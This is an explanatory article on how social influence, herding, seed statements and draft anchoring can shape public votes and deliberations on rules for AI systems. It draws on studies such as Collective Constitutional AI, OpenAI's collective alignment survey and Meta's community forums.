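# Social influence and herding in public votes on rules for AI

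## How public votes on AI rules work

In a public vote on AI rules, the organisation that sets up and runs the vote, called the convener, asks members of the public to propose rules for how AI systems should behave, or for how people should use them, and to vote on the proposals. AI companies have convened such votes since at least 2023, and schools, universities and students' unions now hold their own. In many of these votes, people see other participants' proposals before they vote, and in some they also see running totals. Every vote has to list the items in some order. What appears on the screen can therefore change what people vote for and which proposals get any votes at all.

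### What people vote on

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or guide an AI model. The name comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which a language model judges which draft answers best fit a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and training pushes the model towards those answers. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

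Neither company lets the public decide the text of its rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one input among several. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people and, after internal review, adopted some of the resulting proposals and deferred or rejected others.

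When Anthropic replaced the constitution of its Claude models in January 2026, it took advice from outside experts and mentioned no public vote. It has since talked with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says these conversations "might inform" the constitution. The old constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways. A vote produces short rules, each approved on its own, which fit into a list much more easily than into a long explanation.

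Schools and universities deal with something more familiar: policies on when staff and students may use AI. Universities write most of these without students and concentrate on penalising misuse, as Seki, Vijay and Kotturi (2026), in *Participatory, not Punitive*, point out. There are exceptions, and their formats vary a lot:

- Students at the University of Warwick had a motion to vote on in autumn 2026. Deakin (2026), in *Students are lobbying for a university-wide ethical AI stance*, explains that it would commit their union to lobby for limits on AI in teaching and for a guarantee that AI never grades student work. It would bind the union, not the university.
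- At a British students' union, The SU (2026), a proposal on lecturers' use of AI needed at least 10 up-votes, and 10 more up-votes than down-votes, within six weeks. It then reached the agenda of the union's Student Forum as one of the three most up-voted proposals.
- In Boston in July 2026, student delegates from all 50 US states passed an AI policy for schools by 82 votes to 16. The photograph in AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026) shows them voting with raised hands, in full view of one another.
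- In Finland, 470 students took part in discussions that produced 258 recommendations, which University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* describes as input for the university's guidelines.

Other institutions draft AI rules without putting them to a vote. More than 1,200 first-year students at Stanford (2026) worked on AI policy as a course assignment, and BISLA's *AI AWARE UNIVERSITIES* announces four student workshops in a project involving six universities.

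### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

The most direct use of a public vote to train a model is still an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) described the whole procedure in *Collective Constitutional AI* and published the voting data.

The organizers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matched to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because the company's tools did not track it. They screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, since pilot runs without that filter had brought in more junk submissions.

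Participants then opened a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The page told them that their votes would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Below the instructions was a modified version of Polis, an open-source wiki survey in which participants vote on items and also add items for others to vote on. Polis shows one statement at a time and groups participants by their votes. Each statement was a short proposed rule or opinion, and participants chose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The page described the rules as "contributed by people like you", which was true of most of them, but the researchers had written 21 to start the vote.

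Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could propose a rule, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. This requirement reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also meant that nearly everyone who proposed a rule had already read a couple of dozen rules by other people.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed those that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand. They rewrote some others, for example changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." After moderation, 275 statements remained, about a quarter of those submitted.

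The participants cast 38,252 votes. The published average is 34 votes per person, but dividing the votes by 1,002 participants gives about 38. The published average may have been calculated over more people, since a chart in the paper shows two opinion groups of 708 and 386. That makes 1,094 people, or just under 35 votes each. Huang and colleagues do not say who the extra 92 were.

The typical participant voted on well under a fifth of the 275 surviving statements. If all the votes fell on those 275, the average statement received about 139 votes from a pool of a thousand people.

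Those who did vote largely agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. When most proposals are popular, fairly small differences in support determine which rules make the final list, so a modest distortion in the votes can change which rules are included.

The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies together each opinion group's estimated rate of agreement, and kept those above a cut-off. They merged near-duplicates by hand and rewrote each remaining statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's own 58 and reports roughly 50% overlap in ideas between the two lists. The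 public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics. The result is now mainly of historical interest.

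### What participants see in other kinds of vote

Polis users vote on one statement at a time, while users of All Our Ideas, a wiki survey platform that Citizens Foundation provides, choose between two. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project used All Our Ideas to ask what OpenAI should worry about, with OpenAI taking part as what the organisers called a committed audience. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 demographically representative Americans spent two weeks comparing pairs of statements about AI safety, each completing the phrase "I want to make sure..." Participants could add their own statements, which made up 44 of the 136 in the pool after moderation.

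All of the top five statements came from participants, which Citizens Foundation takes as proof that the public enlarged the experts' agenda. This is unlikely to be chance, because if authorship had nothing to do with rank, the probability of the participants' 44 statements filling all five places would be about 0.3 percent. Quality may explain the result, but so may the number of comparisons. A statement added partway through will usually appear in fewer comparisons, and scores based on fewer comparisons vary more, which makes both very high and very low ranks more likely. It is hard to say how much this contributed without knowing how many comparisons each statement appeared in.

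Overall, participants wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any single technical risk, and worried about misuse and about overreliance on systems people do not fully understand. Six participants later discussed the results with OpenAI at a roundtable. OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and said it would consider the findings in its broader work on public input, but it did not promise to adopt the ranking.

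A collective dialogue is more structured. The convener takes a few hundred people through the same sequence of explanations and open questions online, and they write answers and vote on some of each other's. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) used a platform called Remesh to find out what the US public wants from chatbots that discuss mental health. About 300 people first read a description of the topic with example chatbot exchanges, then considered their own experiences and the trade-offs involved. They then wrote more than 1,000 statements about outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid and values it should respect.

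Only about 10 people voted on each statement. If 60 percent of the population agrees with a statement, a sample of 10 can show anywhere from about 30 to 90 percent agreement, so raw percentages would have been little use. The team therefore used a statistical model to predict the missing votes and combined these with the real ones. GPT-4 condensed the best-supported statements into draft objectives, seven mental health experts revised them, and about 300 people in a second dialogue voted on the revised text. Overall support for the final sets of objectives was between 96 and 98 percent. The second vote is much stronger evidence than the first because people voted on the actual wording, so the result didn't rely on predictions.

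Deliberative polls differ most from a quick online vote. A convener recruits a representative sample of people, gives them a questionnaire, lets them read balanced briefing material and talk in moderated small groups, and then gives them the same questionnaire again. Participants hear each other's views in the group discussions but answer the questionnaire privately.

| Kind of process | What a participant does | What a participant sees before voting |
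|---|---|---|
| Wiki survey with single statements (Polis; Collective Constitutional AI, 2023) | Votes agree, disagree or pass; may add statements | One statement at a time, written by the convener or by other participants; some conveners also show results so far |
| Wiki survey with pairs (All Our Ideas; Citizens Foundation, for OpenAI, 2023) | Picks one of two statements; may add statements | Two statements side by side, either of which may come from another participant |
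| Collective dialogue (Remesh; Konya and colleagues) | Answers open questions, then votes on some of the other answers | An explanation of the topic, chatbot examples, and a small selection of other people's statements |
| Separate survey (OpenAI, 2025) | Ranks four chatbot answers to the same prompt and gives reasons | The prompt, the four answers and some ready-made scoring criteria, with no one else's rankings |
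| Deliberative poll | Fills in the same questionnaire before and after discussion | Only the questions the first time; briefing material, experts and other people's arguments the second time |

### How other people's views can change a vote

Social influence is any change in a person's vote or proposal caused by seeing what others said or chose. Herding is the kind of social influence that moves votes towards the choices already visible. Suppose Dana is mildly against the rule "The AI should refuse to write school essays." Just before she votes, the page shows that 80 percent of the first 200 voters agreed, and this leads her to click "Agree". Her vote is an example of herding. If seeing the result had instead annoyed her into a firm "Disagree", that would have been social influence but not herding.

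If the page lists rules by popularity, the essay rule rises to the top, and its position brings it more readers and more support. This is called cumulative advantage, where early support for an item leads to further support through visibility or imitation.

An order effect is a change in answers caused only by the sequence in which items appear, without any influence from other people. If Dana reads a rule about cheating in exams just before the essay rule, she may well be harsher on the essays than if she had read the essay rule first.

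Exposure means how many people, and which people, saw a statement. The essay rule might have 80 percent support among the 40 people who saw it, all of whom logged in on the first evening. Their votes are fairly weak evidence of what the other 960 people think.

Dana could have followed the majority for two reasons. She may have thought that other people knew something she didn't. Some of them may be teachers, for example, who have seen what happens to a class when a chatbot does the homework. Social psychologists call this informational influence. Or she may simply have disliked being the odd one out, which they call normative influence.

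Informational influence can be helpful. Konya and colleagues observe that when people judge a rule, they mix what they want to happen with a prediction of what the rule will do. Dana's prediction about essays could be wrong, and other voters might help her correct it, though they can teach her much less about what she wants. However, a vote total is only as informative as the independent judgments behind it. If most of the 160 people who agreed were following the first ten, Dana believes she has learned from 160 people when she is learning from ten.

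The wish to fit in depends more on who is watching. A student in Boston who raises a hand can expect people nearby to notice. In Collective Constitutional AI, people voted through a web page and the researchers knew them only by a random number, so they had little to gain socially from going along with others. A secret ballot weakens this pressure, but people voting alone still get just as much information from a visible total.

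### Changed votes and changed exposure

A result can shift because people change their votes. It can also shift without anyone changing their opinion, because the process changes which statements receive votes and who casts them.

A made-up example for the essay rule shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 100 of them see the rule, and 60 of those would agree with it if left alone. If the page shows a running total and ten people change their votes from "Disagree" to "Agree", support rises from 60 to 70 percent.

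Suppose instead that the software hides the running total and shows the rule to only 12 people, who all vote honestly and without being influenced by anyone. The measured support would normally be within about 28 points of the true figure, compared with about 10 points if 100 people voted. The rule could therefore end up near the top of the list or well below the cut-off, largely by luck. If the 12 are mostly teachers, the result will also lean towards what teachers think, however carefully each of them voted.

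The most extreme case is a rule that receives no votes because nobody proposes it. Someone who has just read 30 statements may decide the subject is covered, or may write a variation on one of them. Here social influence shapes what people propose. This affects the result because voters never see the missing rule, and the voting data doesn't show that it is missing.

The proposals people see can also change without social influence. In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators removed about three-quarters of the submissions, and the software could only show people the rest. Removing a duplicate does little harm, but when an unusual proposal is removed as irrelevant, the convener, rather than herding, has decided the outcome before participants can vote.

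Cumulative advantage can affect both how people vote and which proposals get exposure. At The SU, proposals needed 10 up-votes and a margin of 10 within six weeks to advance. If students could see the count as it grew, early up-votes might have persuaded some of them to add their own. The threshold also limited which proposals the Executive Committee discussed, so one that stalled at nine up-votes would not have reached the committee, even if it would have done well there.

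The two problems need different remedies and different evidence. Hiding the running total keeps Dana from being swayed by the 80 percent figure, but it won't help a rule that only 12 people saw. Showing every rule to the same number of people fixes the uneven exposure, but voters can still be swayed by the total. To find out whether seeing the totals changed people's votes, the convener has to compare them with similar people who saw no totals. Checking for uneven exposure requires a record of who saw each statement, including those who saw it and did not vote.

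## Choosing between separate judgments and discussion

Before choosing software, a convener has to decide whether to record what people think on their own or what they think after hearing from others. To collect separate judgments, it has to hide each participant's proposals as well as votes from the others, which rules out an ordinary wiki survey. Discussion requires bringing people together at the same time and usually paying them.

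AI companies have used both methods. OpenAI collected separate judgments for its 2025 study, while Meta held a discussion forum every year from 2022 to 2025, according to a list kept by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab.

### The case for separate judgments

People's predictions of what a rule will do are often wrong. If their errors are independent, many of them cancel out in the average, as when one voter overestimates how much students will cheat with chatbots and another underestimates it.

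How well people's errors cancel out depends heavily on whether those errors are independent. When the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* judgments is only as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the average is only as accurate as that of about 10 independent judgments. One persuasive comment that everybody reads could therefore make a large survey little more accurate than a small committee. People who vote separately still share some errors because they read the same news and answer the same questions, so keeping them apart only stops the vote itself from adding more shared errors.

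Keeping participants separate also makes repeated proposals informative. If five people who cannot see each other's proposals all suggest that a chatbot should admit when it is unsure, the convener knows that none of them copied the idea from another.

OpenAI's collective alignment study followed this logic. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and publishes the resulting dataset of criteria for judging chatbot answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read up to 20 invented user prompts, many of them on contentious questions such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four chatbot answers and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (an answer should avoid this) to 10 (an answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. Nobody saw the criteria other participants wrote.

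People ranked the answers before they saw the criteria for that prompt, so those criteria could not affect the ranking. But they read six ready-made criteria before writing their own, so the convener could still influence them, even though the design kept participants from influencing one another.

OpenAI compared the rankings with its own rules by having a reasoning model apply the Model Spec to rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

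The main drawback of this design is that each written-in criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, or roughly 15 per prompt. If everyone who read a prompt saw the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of those 15 had a single rating. A rating of 10 on one of those nine shows that one person cares a lot about it, but not whether the other 16 or so people who read the prompt would have agreed, objected or been indifferent.

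This matters when someone combines the ratings. Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that only its author rated, at 10, therefore scores the same as one that 16 people mildly favour, with an average rating of 5 (10 × 1 = 5 × 2). The team also made a shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt with the highest average ratings. People probably rate their own ideas highly, which would give criteria that nobody else rated an advantage here, although the team first merged near-duplicates and adjusted their scores.

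Despite the thin ratings, the scores are a decent rough guide to which answers a group will like. In a follow-up, 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The scores also matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three pairs of answers in four. However, they are weak evidence of how many people support any particular criterion.

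A convener could fix this by first closing the call for proposals and then asking a new group of people to rate all of them. The proposals would still be independent and each would get more than one rating, but the convener would need to pay for a second round.

A more basic limitation is that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. OpenAI gives the example of people who don't consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot when they judge whether it may write erotica. OpenAI says better methods would allow more time for deliberation.

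### The case for discussion

Many questions about AI are new to the people answering them. Someone who has never thought about whether a chatbot should use emotional cues can still pick an answer in five seconds, and might pick a different one tomorrow. The average of 1,000 such answers is precise, but hardly any of the people who gave them hold a settled opinion. In a discussion, people hear about trade-offs they had missed, sometimes from those a rule would affect most, and are then more likely to reach a view they would stand by.

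Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, write that ordinary polls collect readily available opinions, while deliberative polls try to find out what the public would think after proper consideration. They point out that participants in a deliberative poll can only choose among options that somebody else fixed in advance. The result is also hypothetical, and people who never had the discussion may not recognise it as their own opinion.

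The largest published example on chatbots is the deliberative poll that Meta and Stanford held in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Over a weekend, they discussed 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two questionnaires without any discussion.

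Participants talked in 166 groups of about ten, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Software moderated the discussions. It runs a queue of speakers and privately nudges people who have been quiet, as Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. Nobody asks the group to reach agreement. The same paper describes a randomized trial in Finland in which opinions shifted by similar amounts whether people met in person with a moderator, on a video call with a moderator, or on this platform without one. On this evidence, online discussion changes opinions about as much as meeting in person, and it is much cheaper.

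After the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent in the US and from 65.8 to 74.6 percent in Spain. Agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both countries. Participants became both more favourable towards AI and more aware of a specific fault, which looks more like learning than a general change in mood.

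These are before-and-after figures, without the control group's changes subtracted. The arguments may not explain all of the change either, because some people may have changed their minds after trying a chatbot. The share of US participants who had ever used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent. Also, only 39 percent of the 3,974 people whom the organisers invited to the discussions took part and finished, compared with 74 percent of the people assigned to the control group. People willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from those who aren't, even when their age and education match.

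### How much discussion changes opinions

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used the control groups to measure what discussion added. They wanted to know whether people had changed places in how strongly they supported a proposal or had all drifted in the same direction, which would fit simple conformity. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which is based on whether, in each pair of participants, the person who supported a proposal more before the discussion still supported it more afterwards. τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it, so it equals 1 if no pair reverses and 0 if half of them do.

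In the 2023 forum, the median τ across 44 questions was 0.327 for discussion participants and 0.385 for the control group. τ was lower for the participants on 41 of the 44 questions. The table shows these figures converted into reversed pairs, along with results from an earlier Meta forum about the metaverse.

| | 2022 forum: discussion | 2022 forum: surveys only | 2023 forum: discussion | 2023 forum: surveys only |
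|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Reversed pairs per 100 | 38 | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Median change in variance (how spread out opinions are) | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| "No opinion" answers, before and after | 7.3%, 3.3% | 9.4%, 7.6% | 9.2%, 5.9% | 8.3%, 8.2% |

The effect of discussion is very consistent but quite small. It reversed about three pairs in every hundred, on top of the 31 that reversed when people answered the questionnaire twice without discussion. Many of those 31 are probably noise, since few people can reproduce their own answers on a scale from 0 to 10. A convener who ran a discussion without a control group would see about 34 reversals in every hundred pairs and attribute far too many of them to the discussion.

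Discussion helped people form opinions. In 2023, "no opinion" answers fell by about a third among people who discussed the questions and hardly changed in the control group. But discussion didn't reliably bring people's opinions closer together. In 2022, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions among people who had discussed them.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that reshuffling is a sign of real reconsideration, but it could also come from herding inside the small groups. If each group drifted towards the view of its most confident speaker, and those speakers disagreed, people in different groups would change places and τ would fall without anyone having learned much. A convener would have to compare the groups to tell which had happened.

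To study what moved people's opinions, the same researchers analysed transcripts of a 2021 event with 617 participants from US colleges. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements for how far each supported a proposal, whether it was new, and whether the speaker backed it up. In groups where the average statement was half a point more supportive (on a scale from 0 to 2), average opinion moved about 0.8 points further towards support (on a scale from 0 to 10). Participants who said nothing on the topic moved in the same direction, but somewhat less.

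The link was stronger in groups whose speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, though a vivid anecdote can persuade people even when it is unrepresentative. New information made no detectable difference, which fits poorly with the idea that people change their minds mainly because they learn new facts. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who had already changed their minds after reading the briefing would have spoken accordingly.

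Later forums have covered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. In October 2024, participants discussed how proactive and personalized agents should be (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, took part in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to those too with safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

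Discussion can reveal the conditions under which people would accept a rule, as the answer about safeguards shows. If people had voted separately on "AI agents may handle users' finances", many would simply have disagreed, and the convener would never have learned which condition would change their minds. A survey could offer that condition as an option, but only if the convener had already thought of it.

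### When a changed vote is learning

Dana, who was mildly against the rule on school essays, might change her vote because a teacher's story corrects her prediction of what the rule would do. Or somebody might point out that richer pupils already pay tutors for this kind of help. That might not change her predictions, but it might remind her that she cares about fairness, which she hadn't connected with the rule. Both changes are learning in an ordinary sense, even though the second concerns a value. But if she votes yes only to fit in, her vote no longer shows what she thinks.

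AI rules are partly matters of value, so nobody can sort these cases by checking Dana's vote against a correct answer. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a public has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. They recommend treating the results of such exercises as a compass, which shows a direction without prescribing a route. On this view, discussion can't distort the public's true opinion, because separate votes and discussed votes each produce their own version of public opinion.

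That is partly persuasive, but it doesn't make every influence acceptable. Revel and Pénigaud themselves say that a reasonable picture of what a group wants must not be arbitrary and must respond to real changes in people's preferences. If the essay rule would have failed had someone else spoken first, we can learn very little about the participants from its success. A similar test for one voter, Dana, is whether she would keep her new vote if she found out what had caused it. She would probably keep it if she realised that the teacher's story had convinced her, but she might well drop it if she learned that the 160 people she had followed were themselves following ten.

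A simpler test is whether people stick to their changed answers in private. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, put moral dilemmas to 165 people, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some of them each joined a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers and all gave the same scripted answers. The participant spoke near the end and then filled in a private form. In this group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from what the same person wrote on the form, so a show of hands in such a group would have recorded a majority that didn't exist.

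Other participants heard what they believed was an AI system give an answer and a short reason for it. Their spoken answers shifted about as far as those of people facing the human majority, but only 2.6 percent of those answers differed from the ones on their private forms. When the supposed AI gave no reasons, it had much less influence. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the reasons changed people's actual views. This seems plausible, but the human majority never gave reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons from people would have had the same effect. Facing six unanimous strangers on camera also puts people under much more pressure than most discussions do. Still, private ballots are easy to run, and this result makes it hard to justify counting spoken answers or raised hands instead.

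Privacy doesn't protect people from a one-sided selection of comments. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media* (Szymanski, Cross and colleagues, 2025), 300 people looked at ten inkblots and chose the best of four descriptions for each, such as "map" or "explosion". About two weeks later, 242 of them chose again. Some got no new information, some first reread their own earlier comment, and the rest read five anonymous comments in favour of either the most popular description or the runner-up, with a note saying that this description was one of the popular choices.

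The comments had a large effect. Compared with people who simply chose again, people who read comments for the most popular description had 2.37 times the odds of choosing it, and people who read comments for the runner-up had 4.34 times the odds of choosing it. For example, someone with a 30 percent chance of picking the runner-up would have about a 65 percent chance after reading comments for it. When people read comments for the runner-up, the top two descriptions swapped places for seven of the ten inkblots. Each group had only about 60 people, so some of those swaps may have been due to chance.

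Inkblots have no right answer, so the comments weren't correcting mistakes. They might have helped people see something, since a shape can start to look like a map once somebody mentions the coastline. The result is arbitrary because the researchers chose which description to promote and picked the best-written comments for it. A convener who chooses which arguments participants read has the same power. Showing equally good arguments on each side would limit that power, though someone would still have to judge whether they are equally good.

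People who had been confident the first time changed their opinions much less. Voters with firm views about an AI rule should therefore be harder to sway than these participants were. But on unfamiliar technical rules, voters may be as easy to sway as the participants were about inkblots.

Outside the laboratory, a majority's influence is less clear. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, studied a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers judge who behaved badly. After 18 hours, the site labels each thread with the most upvoted verdict. Across 4,695 threads, disagreement did not fall once the label appeared. Compared with just before the label, newcomers gave the same verdict somewhat more often when it concerned only the person who posted, but less often when it covered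 everyone in the story.

The clearest change was that more people commented without giving a verdict. If something similar happened in a vote on AI rules, showing people the majority view would reduce the number of votes as well as change some of them. But only 1 percent of users gave verdicts both before and after the label appeared, so the study mostly compares early commenters with late ones. The early commenters could also already read one another's verdicts. The study is fairly weak evidence about whether people change their minds, but reasonable evidence that they don't simply follow the majority.

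### Voting twice

A convener can get both kinds of information by holding a private vote, letting people discuss the rules or read one another's reasons, then holding a second private vote and publishing both results.

Suppose 100 people vote twice on three rules:

| Rule | Agree before | Agree after | People who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 60 | 60 | None |
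| The AI should refuse to write school essays | 60 | 60 | 20 in each direction |
| The AI should ask before it spends a user's money | 45 | 70 | 25, all towards "Agree" |

With only one vote, whether before or after the discussion, the first two rules would look identical. The paired votes show that opinion on the essay rule is unsettled, so another discussion might easily give a different result. The rule about money would fail if people voted separately and pass comfortably after discussion. Publishing both figures lets outsiders decide how much to trust the change, and anyone who thinks the briefing was slanted can rely on the first vote.

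The convener also needs a group that votes twice with no discussion in between, as in the inkblot experiment and the Meta forums. Because people change their answers on their own, only a comparison with this group shows how much of the switching the discussion caused. This group is the most expensive part of the design after the discussion, and the easiest to leave out.

Voting twice has other drawbacks. Some people don't return for the second vote, as with 19 percent of the inkblot participants, so the convener should compare the two votes only among those who cast both. People may also stick to an answer because they have already given it, which would hide some of the effect of the discussion. Waiting a week or two between votes might weaken their memory of the first answer, but more participants would probably drop out. The convener also has to announce beforehand which vote will decide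 the result, so that it can't choose the one it prefers after seeing both.

If the aim is mainly to help people accept the outcome, they can vote once and then hear from one another. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 people and proposals about work, such as a higher minimum wage. An AI interviewer had already recorded people talking about their lives and opinions. Participants in the experiment voted on a proposal, and some then explored a chart that placed each interviewee by predicted support for it. Clicking on an interviewee played clips of that person describing relevant experiences. Participants then saw the decision.

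People who used the chart found the process more legitimate and trusted it more, even though every participant saw some decisions go against their preferences. They also reported understanding others better and saw them as more rational. They weren't consistently more willing to talk to people they disagreed with, perhaps because the chart made some divisions more obvious.

People voted before exploring the chart, so it couldn't influence their votes on that proposal. A convener could use the same order to get some of the goodwill that comes from discussion while keeping the judgments separate. But nobody could use what they learned from others to reconsider their vote. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality, because a well-designed chart might make people as content with a bad rule as with a good one.

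### How an existing draft holds people back

Discussions about AI rules often start from an existing draft, and people tend to suggest small edits to it even when they would have written something quite different. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, give the example of a professor who drafts a rule for a research lab and asks students to revise it, two at a time. The students may want very different rules, but they propose modest changes because a large edit takes effort and can feel confrontational.

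Tu and Goel turn this into a mathematical model. Every possible version of a rule sits on a line from 0 to 1. In each round, two randomly chosen people with ideal versions *U* and *V* revise the current draft, *O*. The new draft is

(1 − λ) × median(*U*, *V*, *O*) + λ × *O*

The median is the middle of the three positions. If both people want to move the draft in the same direction, the median is the ideal of the person who wants the smaller change. If they want to move it in opposite directions, the median is the draft, so nothing changes. λ (lambda) measures how strongly the draft holds people back, from 0 (no effect) to nearly 1 (an almost complete effect).

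In this example, the essay rule is placed on a line from 0, where the AI refuses all help, to 1, where it writes whole essays on request. The draft is at 0.2, and the two people revising it would like 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows where they end up after one round. The last column uses Tu and Goel's formulas to calculate how long a starting text keeps its influence. If one series of discussions starts with a draft at 0 and another with a draft at 1, the column gives the number of rounds before the average gap between them shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

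| Strength of anchoring (λ) | New draft after one round | Rounds until the gap shrinks to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | At most 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4 to 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 11 to 22 |

If the original draft anchors them strongly, two people who both want the AI to help with most of an essay agree on a new draft under which it still refuses nearly everything. Anyone who reads only the new draft would conclude that their views were close to the original author's.

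Tu and Goel prove that anchoring also has a benefit in discussions that go on long enough. Small steps stop any one pair from moving the draft far from what most people want. If people's ideal versions are spread evenly along the line, the long-run draft without anchoring is on average about 14 percent further from people's ideals than the best possible draft. At a λ of 0.8, the figure is below 2 percent. For some divided populations, anchoring makes no difference to the long-run quality.

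Public consultations rarely last 11 rounds, let alone 22. A convener that holds only one or two will mostly get the drawback of discussion, and whoever writes the first draft will have more say than the participants. How much more is uncertain, because the model is purely theoretical and nobody has measured λ for discussions of AI rules. Real rules also vary in more than one way. A draft rule about essays might lead people to argue over how much help to allow and never ask whether teachers should be able to see the chats.

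The simplest precaution is to ask people what they want before they see a draft. OpenAI did a version of this in its 2025 study, where participants judged chatbot answers and never had to read or edit the Model Spec. The company then had to infer the rules from participants' rankings and comments, and it didn't ask them afterward whether the proposed changes were what they had meant.

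## Writing the first statements and admitting new ones

A wiki survey doesn't start from a draft, but the convener usually writes some seed statements and adds them to the pool before voting opens so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Even if the page never shows a vote total, these seeds can influence people by giving them an idea of which topics belong in the vote, how specific a rule should be and what sort of opinion is acceptable.

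### How people copy what they find

Solomon and Wash (2012), in *Bootstrapping Wikis*, tested the effect of seeds on 96 students, who agreed to write about university courses for at least 20 minutes in return for extra credit. They gave each student a separate new wiki, assigned at random to be blank or to start with facts about courses, opinions about courses, or only headings and links to empty pages.

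Students copied the type of content they found. After adjustment for how much each student wrote, the share of sentences containing facts was 26 percentage points higher among students who had seen facts than among those who had seen opinions. The share containing opinions was 14 points higher among those who had seen opinions. Students could not read each other's work, so the seeds must have caused these differences.

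Students with a blank wiki also wrote more, averaging 19.7 sentences compared with 10.0. They may have had more time to write because they had nothing to read. Still, the result suggests that seeds may not always encourage people to contribute.

Where the examples come from can also affect how varied people's ideas are. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants saw only other people's ideas before writing their own, while others saw many ideas from an AI model. Two ideas from the groups shown many AI ideas were further apart in meaning than two from the human-only group about 65 percent of the time. If the examples had made no difference, the figure would have been 50 percent. This comparison measures only variety, so it doesn't show that AI-written seed statements would lead to better rules.

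### The 21 seeds in Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues used seed statements because participants in pilots without them were often confused and made out-of-scope proposals. They wrote 21, seven based on the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. The others covered a deliberately wide range, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty first.

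They thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference to the final list. After moderation there were 275 statements, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

This argument is reasonable for later voters. If the software picked evenly from 275 statements, someone's first 30 votes would include only two or three seeds. But participants needed 30 votes before they could propose a rule, so while the pool contained only seeds, anyone with a proposal had to vote on all 21 first. Even with 60 statements in the pool, the first 30 votes would have included about ten seeds. The people who wrote the early proposals had therefore just read many of the seeds, and later participants read those proposals, so a seed could influence people who never saw it.

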